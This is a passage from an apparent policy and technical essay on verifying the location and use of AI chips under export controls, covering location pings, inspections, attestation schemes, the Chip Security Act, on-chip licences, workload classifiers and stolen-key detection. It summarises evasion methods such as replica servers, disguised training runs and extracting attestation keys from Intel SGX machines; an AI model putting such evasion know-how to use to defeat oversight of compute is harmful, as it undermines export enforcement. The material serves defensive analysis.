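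CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This strongly supports starting with pings, since the result doesn't depend on one favourable set of assumptions. But a simulation can't establish how well smugglers would evade either method, and Feldgoise says pings still have serious limitations. The researchers want the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, to initially accept any method that meets the four criteria. They see inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results.

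Avellar and Grunewald broadly agree, rating both pings and on-site inspections as highly effective. They would save the inspections for high-risk exports and unexplained anomalies. They rate video inspections lower because an owner can stage the scene or fake the feed with AI.

They are more optimistic than CSET about making owners send chips back. Their "random return requests", which seem close to CSET's mail-in inspections, also get their highest rating. How well the requests work depends heavily on the notice period, because an owner with a few days' warning could fly a GPU from Shanghai to Singapore and post it from there.

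Inspectors don't need to look at every chip. If a fraction *f* of the chips is missing and inspectors pick *k* at random, the chance that they notice at least one gap is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

In the cluster of 10,000 GPUs, 30 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing an owner who had sold a tenth of them. If the owner had sold only 1%, it would take about 300 checks to reach 95%.

This calculation assumes that inspectors can recognise a missing chip. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, stood in for equipment that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend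 that inspectors confirm the machines work and check the labels for tampering.

Attestation would make such a trick much harder. An inspector could send a nonce to each sampled GPU and check the signature against the export record. A replica would fail because it has no key to sign with. The owner might forward the nonce to the real GPU in Shanghai, but if the inspection took place in Singapore, the detour would add at least 25 milliseconds to the reply. The inspector's laptop could detect this delay because it is in effect a landmark a few metres from the chip.

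Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act mentions "periodic" inspections but does not require random or short-notice ones, which gives an owner time to move hardware before the inspectors arrive.

### Binding a virtual machine to a data centre

A customer worried about physical attacks needs to know who controls the building, and round-trip times may not show this. If someone moves a server from a guarded data centre to a warehouse 20 km away, the round trip changes by about 0.2 milliseconds, which ordinary network variation can easily hide.

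Rezabek and colleagues designed Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) for this purpose. It combines evidence from the processor with evidence from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. In the harder case, an operator rents a whole physical server and controls its hypervisor. Roughly, the check works like this:

1. As the server starts, its firmware and Intel's Trusted Execution Technology record the firmware, bootloader and hypervisor in the physical TPM.
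2. The confidential virtual machine gets a virtual TPM, a software version of the chip. Its attestation key is locked to the host's measurements, so a host that started different software can't use it.
3. The virtual machine obtains a signed report from the Intel processor and another from the virtual TPM.
4. The verifier checks the first against Intel's certificates and the second against the cloud provider's.
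5. It compares the measurements that appear in both, to establish that the two reports describe the same virtual machine.

The last step guards against a mix-and-match attack. A dishonest operator could rent a genuine cloud server and collect its TPM report, while running the customer's program on another server at home with equipment attached to the memory. Each server's report would be valid on its own. The firmware measurement is not distinctive enough to link the two reports, so the verifier also has to compare later registers, such as those for the kernel and applications.

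The researchers proved that DCEA behaves like an ideal TEE that knows its location, even when all the host software is malicious. Their proof uses universal composability, a method for showing that an attacker gains nothing from the differences between a real protocol and an idealised service, even when other protocols run alongside the real one. The proof assumes that the provider physically protects its servers and certifies only TPMs inside its own data centres. If the provider certified a TPM somewhere else, such as in a warehouse, the location guarantee would fail even though the proof would still be valid.

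They also built DCEA on rented Google Cloud servers with Intel's TDX. In their tests, it countered six kinds of attack by hostile software, including forged measurements and tampering with the communication channel, and they describe its effect on performance as minimal.

DCEA doesn't yet work on every platform. AMD's SEV-SNP has no runtime registers to compare with the TPM's. In clouds that use a paravisor, the virtual TPM and the processor measure different components, so the comparison fails there too. Arm's design has suitable registers, but Rezabek and colleagues knew of no mass-market hardware that implements it.

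The design relies on the cloud provider being neutral, because attacking its own servers would lose it far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain. This assumption is reasonable for a customer of a large cloud company who distrusts a smaller service that rents the company's machines. If the link to the TPM fails, the customer still has the ordinary protection of the TEE. The assumption is much less useful to a government when the suspected smuggler owns the data centre. DCEA also locates the virtual machine and its CPU, but not the GPUs that export controls cover.

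### Lists of processors in secure sites

A simpler option is an allow-list of processors known to be in secure sites. Intel gives each server processor a Protected Platform Identifier (PPID), which every TDX virtual machine on that processor can read. The list-keeper confirms where the server is and records its PPID, and the verifier rejects evidence from any processor not on the list, even if the evidence is otherwise valid. This works even in clouds with a paravisor, because the processor's report still contains the PPID.

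As with a laboratory's list of its own machines, a key extracted from any other server is useless. The verifier still has to bind the evidence to the connection so that one machine can't relay another's evidence as its own.

The list's main weakness is that it goes out of date without anyone noticing. If a provider sells old servers, each one stays on the list until someone deletes its entry, and its new owner can work on it in private. Regular pings would reveal a move to another continent but not one across town. The list-keeper therefore needs the provider to report promptly whenever a server leaves its site, and some reason to believe that it will.

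| Method | What it establishes | Who has to be honest | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ping | The chip's key is within a certain distance | The landmark's operator | A copied key, or a move within the same region |
| DCEA | The virtual machine runs on a server that the provider certified | The provider and Intel | A provider that certifies a server elsewhere |
| Processor list | The evidence comes from a processor that someone once located | The list-keeper and the site's operator | A server that moves after listing |
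| Physical inspection | The hardware was there that day | The inspector | Replicas, or a move after the visit |

A laboratory with its own building can keep its own list and has little need for pings. Pings and inspections will be more useful to a government, because they depend least on what the owner says.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Representative Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June, would add a version of the Chip Security Act to the defence bill. The Commerce Department would start assessing possible mechanisms on the day the Act became law, report to Congress within 210 days, and publish draft rules within 270 days. Within a year, it would have to require a mechanism for covered AI chips exported to or moved within foreign countries, so that it could reliably check whether anyone had illegally diverted them. If the Act were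 signed in late December 2026, the draft rules would be due in September 2027 and the requirement that December.

Besides audits and pings, the June text allows periodic "attestations", which here are a company's statements that it can account for all its chips, not signatures from a chip. The company would have to be American, a subsidiary of an American company, or one that the department considers reliable. American companies and their subsidiaries would also have to certify that they keep continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Like DCEA, this option relies on a large operator having more to lose than to gain from cheating. The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies, so it could accept statements from a large American cloud company but require pings from an unknown reseller's customers.

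The Act would not direct the department to require a kill switch, geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area), or a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware. A GPU that fails a location check would therefore keep working unless another rule tied its use to its location. The department could waive requirements if several conditions were all met, including an undue burden on American competitiveness, after giving Congress at least 30 days' notice.

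The *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) has become weaker since it was introduced. Rehman notes that the original version allowed 180 days for the basic mechanisms, not a year. Stronger mechanisms might now take about four years, because the department would have two years to assess them and two more to require them. Under the committee's March 2026 version, the final rule had to make companies report when a mechanism failed to confirm a chip's status. Under the June text, the rule "may" include this requirement. Without it, a company could leave a series of failed pings unreported, and investigators would lose most of the leads that CSET expects to be the main benefit of location checks.

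The government's workload would be small. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the committee's version would require ten more full-time staff at BIS and cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Ten people can write rules and process licences but could not visit many foreign data centres, so companies or outside auditors would have to do most of the checking.

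On 9 December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to passing but not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced it in March. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, from the Swedish news site Techkoll (2026), names the Chip Security Act as one of the three bills in the text. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text requires businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote within days.

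### The dispute over tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, later told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's own representatives had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

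In December 2025 NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, opt-in software for monitoring the performance of chips across data centres. The company confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country chips were in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. A company could use it to notice that some of its GPUs had moved, but a smuggler would not install it. To detect smuggling, a government would have to make something like it a condition of export.

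The association's objection that delay-based checks are untested is more convincing than its objection that they are infeasible. The signatures and timing they rely on are both familiar technology, but Avellar and Grunewald classify the checks as novel because nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls. A trial with GPUs in known places, and a team trying to fake their locations, would settle more than further argument about feasibility.

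Other critics worry about surveillance and compare the Act to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, answers that verifying a location doesn't involve decrypting anything. It also says that companies, not agencies, would receive the location data and would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

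The Action Fund's reply about encryption is sound, because a landmark needs only a signature and a time. Its reply about surveillance is weaker, at least for the June text, which lets the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user and require companies to supply the information. That would give the government much more data than the reply suggests, though supporters can reasonably argue that the record is necessary because without it nobody would notice chips that fail to report.

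Supporters also argue that tracking could make trade easier. The 2025 bill anticipated more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries, and under the June text the department would recommend where chips with security mechanisms might qualify for looser rules. A country now under a broad licence requirement might accept location checks in return for faster approval. But the department would only make recommendations, so buyers would be subject to the checks before knowing whether they would get anything in return.

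Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale and that a location means little without context. Real-time tracking isn't necessary for export control, because an occasional fast reply is enough to rule out a distant country. The point about context is harder to answer. A GPU in Singapore might run regional services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China, and its replies to the landmark would be equally fast in either case. The December defence bill tries to address this separately by directing the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access to AI chips.

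## Limiting how much computing a node may do, and for whom

Because a GPU that fails a location check keeps working, researchers have proposed chips that would enforce limits themselves. Such a chip might stop working unless its permission is renewed, measure how much computing it does, or block its own connection to a large cluster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 ways to control AI computing and finds that most of those built into the chip still need research.

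### Licences that run out

Since a chip's owner can block an order to switch it off, a remote limit has to rely on permission that expires. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design:

1. A small circuit on the chip, called a security block, generates a random nonce.
2. The owner passes the nonce to the authoriser, which could be a regulator.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
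4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry, and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
5. Each operation that the block controls reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops a piece of logic that the chip needs.

Each chip would have thousands of these blocks, so an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need less than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block is tight if each block must also resist physical attacks, but blocks three times as large would still use only 1.5% of the chip's transistors.

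The authoriser would have to produce more signatures. With 10,000 blocks on each GPU and a new licence every day, the 10,000 GPUs in the running example would need 100 million signatures a day, or about 1,160 a second.

Attestation would let the authoriser identify the chip that a licence request comes from. In Petrie's main design, a block stores no secret, so there is nothing to steal, but the block also can't sign anything. An authoriser who receives only a nonce can't tell which chip it came from. The licences would then limit how many chips run but not which ones, and an owner with permission for 10,000 GPUs in Singapore could use it for 10,000 in Shanghai. To license particular chips, the authoriser would need each GPU to sign its blocks' nonces with its attestation key, which can be stolen.

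The blocks require new silicon. A quicker option, which Petrie proposed earlier, puts the licence check in firmware and uses security hardware that chips already have. Ansari describes a version from the RAND Corporation, called offline licensing, in which a GPU with an expired licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. The 10,000 GPUs would then do the work of 100. Attestation would show that a GPU had loaded the firmware that enforces the licence, but a single flaw in that firmware could let every GPU that runs it escape the limit. In 2021 NVIDIA halved the speed at which its GeForce RTX 3060 mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and within weeks it accidentally released a driver that removed the limit.

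An expired licence could also slow a chip gradually. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) simulated an NVIDIA A100 with a tiny amount of added logic that could restrict its memory system while it ran. Cutting one resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80%, and performance settled at the new level within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond.

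Shrinking a shared cache slowed the reading of prompts by up to 80% but barely affected the writing of answers, while adding delay to the same cache did the reverse. An authoriser could therefore target one kind of work, but would have to combine restrictions to slow both. Ma and colleagues assume that nobody can alter the chip itself, and they have tested the idea only in simulation.

### Counting computation

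Petrie's allowance is already a simple meter, since it counts operations. Regulators are interested in meters because some rules depend on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. If each GPU in the running example performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, the cluster reaches that threshold in

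10²⁵ / (10⁴ × 10¹⁵) = 10⁶ seconds,

or about 12 days.

H100 GPUs already have counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. Ansari considers reusing them the cheapest way to meter computing, but also the weakest against a dishonest owner, because NVIDIA designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. Attestation would let the GPU sign each reading together with a nonce and the hash of the firmware that took it, but a meter that resists tampering by its owner needs new hardware.

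Even an accurate reading doesn't show which model the operations went into. A developer can stop and restart training, or split it across clusters. Ansari cites a RAND analysis in which one training run of 5.8 × 10²³ operations could appear as 58 runs of 10²². To add these up, a regulator has to know that they all produced the same model. The researcher Yonadav Shavit has proposed firmware that regularly saves and hashes a model's weights during training, so that inspectors can later repeat parts of the run and check that the results match. Researchers haven't found a way to do this that is both provably secure and efficient.

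A limit on total computation also does little to control models that already exist. Fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a new purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the computation used to train the original model. The hardware in the running example could fine-tune a model at the EU threshold in under three hours.

### Limiting how many chips can work together

GPUs that train a large model together constantly exchange gradients, the corrections each one calculates for the model's weights. GPUs that serve a model to users mostly send out text, which is much less data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using this difference, for example by giving 128 chips fast links to one another but an outside connection that is too slow for gradients.

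Attestation would establish which chips belong to the group. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes encrypting the links between chips. Each chip could then confirm what it is connected to and, if the rules required it, refuse to connect to more than a set number of others.

The limit on the outside connection has to be very low to slow training much. At the serving speed measured in the earlier test of eight GPUs, 128 GPUs would produce about 370 kilobytes of text per second. If the connection allowed ten times that, sending a full set of gradients for a model with a trillion weights (two terabytes, at two bytes per weight) would take about six days. Training needs thousands of such exchanges, so ordinary methods would be far too slow. A US request for public comment mentioned a much looser limit of one gigabyte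 per second. If that limit applied to all 128 GPUs together, the same exchange would take 33 minutes.

Newer training methods exchange far less data. According to Ansari, startups have trained models with up to ten billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections, and one project synchronised its computers only once every 38 minutes. Other research has cut the necessary bandwidth by a factor of a hundred, which would reduce the six days to about 90 minutes. A link limit would therefore slow a forbidden training run but might not prevent it.

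Ansari considers limits inside the chip speculative and limits on the network around it achievable in the near term. Scher and Thiergart expect network limits to need only minor changes to existing technology if inspectors have access to the building. Nobody has published an analysis of which limit would stop the largest training runs without stopping legitimate scientific computing.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

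The proposals so far each enforce one kind of rule. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware whose rules can change as the risks change. In this design, called flexHEG, a second processor known as the guarantee processor intercepts all data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip. It can encrypt them, sign statements about them or block them.

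Both processors are inside an enclosure that detects tampering. If someone tries to open it, a separate circuit erases the secrets inside, including the key that signs statements, and can permanently disable the AI chip. This is meant to defend against the physical attackers whom today's chipmakers exclude from their threat models.

Attestation is central to this design. The guarantee processors in a cluster could combine their records and sign a statement such as "this model took fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train", without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. A government could use the system only to check such claims, or it could also have the guarantee processor enforce rules, such as requiring a licence for large training runs. The processor would stop the chip unless the owner installed a firmware update about every three months, which would prevent owners from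 keeping an old version with a known flaw or outdated rules.

The enclosures could make maintenance awkward. Petrie and colleagues allow several chips to share one, so each server in the running example might have a single enclosure around its eight GPUs. If one GPU in twenty fails each year, technicians would have to open about ten enclosures a week, each time using an authorised procedure that an insider could misuse. Ansari adds that nobody has published how much performance the AI chip would lose by sending all its data through another processor.

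Confidential computing now supports several GPUs at once, as Asad and Grunseid's tests on eight B200s show. Petrie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it did not yet do so, and Ansari still gave this as its main limitation in April 2026. But the tests covered only one server, so a signed record of a training run on thousands of GPUs remains a research problem.

| Mechanism | What attestation contributes | What it needs | Readiness |
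| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licence checked by firmware | Shows that the GPU loaded the right firmware | New firmware | Near-term, but weak against physical attackers |
| Licence checked by security blocks | Identifies the chip that asks | New silicon | Design on paper |
| Meter | Signs the reading | New firmware for existing counters, or new silicon for protected ones | Needs research |
| Link limit | Identifies the chips in the group | Network equipment, or new silicon | Near-term in the network, speculative in the chip |
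| Guarantee processor | Signs statements about the work | A second processor and a sealed enclosure | Early design |

Estimates of how long this would take differ widely. Scher and Thiergart thought in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues expect that very strong physical security and sophisticated checks could take several years. Ansari uses an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become widespread. If chipmakers started in January 2027, the chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

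The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives the widest range of expert estimates, from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Some of this disagreement is about which adversary the device must stop. A device that stops a smuggler could be ready much sooner than one that rival governments would trust to restrain each other.

### Recognising what a GPU is doing

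A government might allow a cluster to serve models but not to train them. Because the same approved software can do both, several studies from 2026 try to infer what a GPU is doing from its physical behaviour.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* tests methods for a verifier who trusts neither the GPU nor the computer around it. In one method, the GPU has to keep a large block of random data in its own memory. At unpredictable moments, the verifier asks for a hash that depends on this data and times the answer. On an H100, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the computer's main memory. A language model with 72 billion weights left too little room for the data in the GPU's memory, so the verifier could detect the model from the delay.

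The test block was 60 gigabytes, so an honest owner would lose three-quarters of a standard H100's memory to the test. The team also gave an H100 and an older T4 puzzles to solve, and the answers came more slowly when a language model was running on the same GPU. These methods show that a GPU is busy but not whether it is training, and the team did not measure how often the methods give false alarms or miss hidden work.

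In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to recognise training from nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, and their classifier was right 98.2% of the time. They then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier. In the last round, they designed the disguises knowing how the previous classifier worked, and the improved classifier detected 43–87% of the disguises it had not seen before.

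The classifier did much better when training used several GPUs, detecting at least 99.6% of disguised runs. This result is more relevant to controlling large clusters, although the tests used at most eight GPUs.

The operator's software can falsify these readings, so Rahman and Tajdari say the method needs protected counters, readings signed with a hardware key and a fresh nonce, and attestation of the monitoring program. Gargiulo and Kulp avoid relying on the operator's software in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) by clamping a sensor around the GPU's power cables. Their classifier used five seconds of current measurements to distinguish training, serving and other work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data.

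Their hardest disguise reduced detection to 48–88%, depending on the model. An extra rule raised this to at least 98%, but they devised the rule with that disguise in mind, so it may work less well against a new one. Disguising the work also cut training speed by 28–69%.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same kind of sensor, but its classifier learned only the permitted work and flagged everything else. The classifier detected all 188 periods of hidden training in a day of recordings, with a typical delay of three seconds.

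| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signal | The GPU's own readings | Current, from an external sensor | Current, from an external sensor |
| Tested on | Nine GPU models | One H200 | One H200 |
| Disguised training detected | 43–87% in the hardest tests | 48–88% in the hardest test, at least 98% with an added rule | At least 99.9% of five-second samples |
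| False alarms | 3.06% of samples without training | None from the added rule when calibrated; the overall rate is not separately stated | One in 8.8 hours of permitted work |

Kimpson's method depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor can learn to ignore training and will give no sign that anything is wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to control what runs on the GPU while they record. The tests also used a very small model and an operator who did not adapt to the monitor.

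False alarms become a problem in large clusters. One alarm every 8.8 hours on each of 10,000 GPUs would be about 1,100 an hour, although a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain. At Rahman and Tajdari's rate, one round of samples from a cluster that was only serving models would wrongly flag about 306 GPUs. A verifier could ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when many connected GPUs raise them together, as they would during a large training run. This helps less if the GPUs are running the same unusual but permitted program, because they may all raise false alarms at once.

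Someone would also have to install and guard 10,000 sensors. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests power meters that detect tampering and attest to their own readings, which would reduce the need for staff on site.

### Old chips, other makers and hidden customers

Limits built into new chips don't affect chips already in use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that existing chips will keep working for a long transition period, during which much of the world's computing power will be outside any such system of limits. The estimated 450,000 smuggled chips in China would still run at full speed. A firmware licence could in theory limit some of them, but an owner who wants to avoid the limit has no reason to install it.

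The old chips' share of the total will shrink. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year and every new chip has a limit. If none of the old chips break, after *n* years they provide a fraction

1/2ⁿ

of the total, or about 6% after four years. But that 6% is as much computing power as the whole world had at the start. The limits would control who can build the largest clusters of the future, not who can do what is possible today.

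Governments also need chipmakers to cooperate. Three companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, make nearly all of the most advanced chips, so a few governments could currently impose a common requirement. Ansari warns that this may not last. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and experts disagree about how far behind it is. Petrie and colleagues concede that any state able to make its own chips could gradually leave an agreement by producing unrestricted chips.

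The last gap is that an approved data centre can rent its GPUs to a forbidden customer even when the chips are genuine, the firmware is current, the location is correct and the licence is valid. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that AI developers can get around controls on hardware by renting it in another country. Preventing this requires checks on people and firms, similar to the "know your customer" rules banks follow.

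Under such rules, a cloud company would find out who ultimately owns a customer, who runs it and what it wants the computing for. Ansari considers this straightforward for one company and rates it achievable in the near term. A 2023 US executive order called for American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, but the government revoked the order in January 2025.

Cloud companies could also count each customer's GPU-hours without looking at the customer's data. At the speed assumed earlier, 10²⁵ operations take about 2.8 million GPU-hours. If each company raised a warning at a tenth of that, a customer who divided the work equally among eleven companies would never trigger one. The companies would therefore have to share their totals and know enough about ownership to recognise one customer behind several names. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme that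 relies less on counting, in which a developer notifies a government or international body before a large training run and the cloud company confirms the notice before providing the GPUs.

Identity checks and chip licences could reinforce each other. A government could renew a data centre's licences only if its customer records pass an audit, which would give the company a strong reason to keep honest records. Neither measure reveals what a known customer will do with the results of the computation. Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip searching software for security flaws can't detect whether its user plans to repair or exploit them.

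### Objections to remote limits

If chips need a signed licence to run, the authoriser's signing key becomes a new target for attackers. A thief could use it to license any number of chips, and destroying every copy would stop all the chips once their licences expired. Petrie suggests keeping backups of the key in different places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign each licence. Licences would last for days so that chips could keep running during a network failure, and in an emergency staff could deliver new licences by satellite or on a storage device.

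These measures reduce the danger but leave two weaknesses. The public key is part of the chip's circuitry, so the authoriser can't replace a stolen signing key for chips already made. Because the allowance returns to zero whenever a chip loses power, a cluster that restarted during a network failure would also stop, even if its licences had days left. That would be serious for a hospital or a power company that relied on the cluster. Slowing unlicensed chips instead of stopping them would limit the harm but leave smugglers with some useful computing power. In flexHEG, the tamper response is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

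Another objection concerns who would hold this power. Ansari expects many countries to reject chips that a foreign government can disable, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, often cited as a model, can't remotely shut down a country's reactors. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system could be abused. They propose requiring several major states to approve every rule, or having the hardware verify claims without enforcing anything.

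Verification alone is easier to defend because it gives governments no new way to switch anything off. Shared approval is hard to design. Nobody has built a prototype, and it is unclear what should happen when a party doesn't respond. If every party had to sign each renewal, any one government could stop the chips by doing nothing. A majority rule would avoid that, but a country in the minority could still lose the use of its chips.

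Manufacturers would gain power too. O'Gara and colleagues present this as a benefit, because a company such as NVIDIA could enforce its terms of service against customers who use cheaper gaming GPUs for AI training. Customers may reasonably object, since a manufacturer could use licences to charge them again for hardware they have bought. Intel already sells a service that unlocks features in its processors for a fee. A law that requires licences could prevent such charges by restricting the grounds for refusing one. FlexHEG's designers want its hardware and software to be open source, which would let outsiders check what the system can do.

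Manufacturers could lose sales to rivals whose chips need no licence. O'Gara and colleagues argue that reliable controls could instead increase sales, because governments would have less need to ban exports. They admit that a government might need extremely high confidence before lifting existing restrictions, and they think the controls are more likely to prevent new restrictions on countries that are neither allies nor adversaries. This is plausible, but the manufacturer would pay for the new hardware years before any government decided whether to relax its rules. The risk to sales will also grow if unrestricted chips from other makers come closer to the performance of American ones.

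## Detecting and recovering from stolen keys

Key releases, location checks and licences all depend on a signature from a chip's private key. TEE.fail showed that evidence signed with a stolen key can pass every check. Detecting theft therefore requires other records, such as where and when someone used the key.

### Signs of a copied key

The clearest sign of a stolen key is the same identity appearing in two places. Guardsquare's *Bypassing the Key Attestation API with Remote Devices* (2026) recommends watching for this on Android phones, where a key from one manufacturer's device should never appear on another manufacturer's device. It also suggests looking for sudden spikes in a key's use. For servers, the verifier can log each session and refuse to open a second one under the same identity. It can't tell which machine is genuine, because both hold the key, so the laboratory should suspend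 both and send someone to inspect the server. Always keeping the earlier session would let a thief who connected first lock out the real server.

Pings can expose copies that never connect at the same moment. Suppose a GPU answers a landmark in Singapore in 5 milliseconds, and an hour later answers one in Tokyo in 5 milliseconds. Each reply puts the key within 750 km of the landmark, and the cities are about 5,300 km apart. One chip would have had to travel at

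(5,300 − 750 − 750) km / 1 hour = 3,800 km/h,

about four times as fast as an airliner.

Counters can reveal a stolen key without information about the chip's location. A TPM's signed reports already include a clock and a count of resets. Suppose that a chip also counts its signatures, and that a thief copies the key when the count is 5,000. The real chip goes on to 5,012. If the thief then signs with 5,001, the count has run backwards and the verifier knows that there are two copies. If the thief guesses 5,013 instead, the verifier accepts the report, but the real chip's next report will also carry 5,013, and the repeated number will expose the copy.

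All three methods work only if the real chip keeps reporting. A thief who owns the chip can switch it off and run only the copy, so no duplicate appears. Verifiers must also share records. If the real node reports to one verifier and the thief uses another, each verifier sees only one machine, which appears to behave normally.

Checking signatures against inventories catches some of the remaining cases. A server that is switched off for repairs can't sign anything, so any signature made with its key during that time must come from a copy. If every server in the running example is off for an hour once every 30 days, this check will detect a copy in constant use after 15 days on average. Staff should also remove the keys of the ten or so GPUs replaced each week and treat any later use of them as an alarm.

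An inspector can run the same test on a suspected smuggler by having a sample of GPUs switched off while a landmark pings them. The inspector should also make the GPUs do some work, because a replica server with a copied key could sign a nonce correctly.

### Slow patches on Intel machines

Revoking one device's certificate is enough when the theft is confined to that device. If a flaw exposes keys across a whole product line, the maker has to release new firmware, raise the security version number and get verifiers to reject anything older. *SoK: SGX.Fail*, a study of Intel's SGX by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, found that this takes much longer.

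SGX assumes that the operating system may be hostile, so Intel distributes security fixes through computer and motherboard makers, who build them into start-up firmware. Researchers downloaded every firmware update they could find from six manufacturers. About 5,300 of these updates were the first to fix one of six serious SGX flaws on a particular product. The median manufacturer took 52 days after public disclosure to release fixes for half of its products, while HP took 25 days and Lenovo 125. An earlier study of ordinary software found that 78.8% of flaws had a fix by the day of disclosure. The true delays for SGX were longer than measured, because the researchers left out products that never got a fix and couldn't see when owners installed the updates.

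Intel gives owners time to update before it marks unpatched machines as out of date. Researchers told Intel about a flaw called ÆPIC Leak in December 2021 and published it on 9 August 2022. Intel planned to stop trusting unpatched machines by March 2023. After the SGX.Fail team complained, it moved the date to 29 November 2022 for some machines and January 2023 for others. Unpatched machines could therefore still get Intel's "trusted" status for at least 112 days after the publication of a flaw that exposed their attestation keys.

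The team used that gap to attack Secret, the blockchain network whose master key TEE.fail extracted again three years later. They bought a vulnerable server and joined the network by its normal procedure, which worked because Intel trusted the machine. They then recovered the master key using only software.

SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* reports that the team warned Secret's developers on 1 October 2022 and that the developers blocked all new nodes three days later. In November they began to readmit processor types that didn't have the flaw. These restrictions stopped thefts from new machines, but every node that had already joined held an encrypted copy of the master key on its disk, and the owner of a vulnerable one could extract it at any later time. The developers estimated that 4% of the nodes were potentially vulnerable, but that figure leaves out anyone who had prepared the attack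 without registering a node. Nobody can establish whether someone else took the key before the team did, and because it hadn't changed since the network's launch in 2020, it could decrypt every private transaction ever made.

CyberLink, which makes the Blu-ray player PowerDVD, couldn't expect film viewers to update their start-up firmware, so PowerDVD kept accepting machines that Intel had marked out of date. The researchers extracted an attestation key from one of these machines and used it to obtain the keys that protect the films.

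An AI laboratory faces the same choice but has more to lose. If it shut down all 10,000 GPUs for 52 days while it waited for firmware, it would lose about 12.5 million GPU-hours. It could reasonably keep using its own enrolled servers, where it controls the host software and the building, and refuse rented servers until they have the fix. A government checking foreign clusters is closer to CyberLink's position, because it depends on thousands of owners to install updates, and some would prefer not to.

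Revocation can also slow down verification. SGX's original scheme signed anonymously, so a verifier couldn't look up a chip's identity in a list of revoked chips, and each check took longer as the number of revoked keys grew. Van Schaik and colleagues calculated that an attacker who published about 720,000 keys from one group of processors could make every check in that group take about an hour. They estimated the cost at $36 million, or $50 a machine. Schemes that reveal each chip's identity to the verifier avoid this problem.

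### Android's leaked keys

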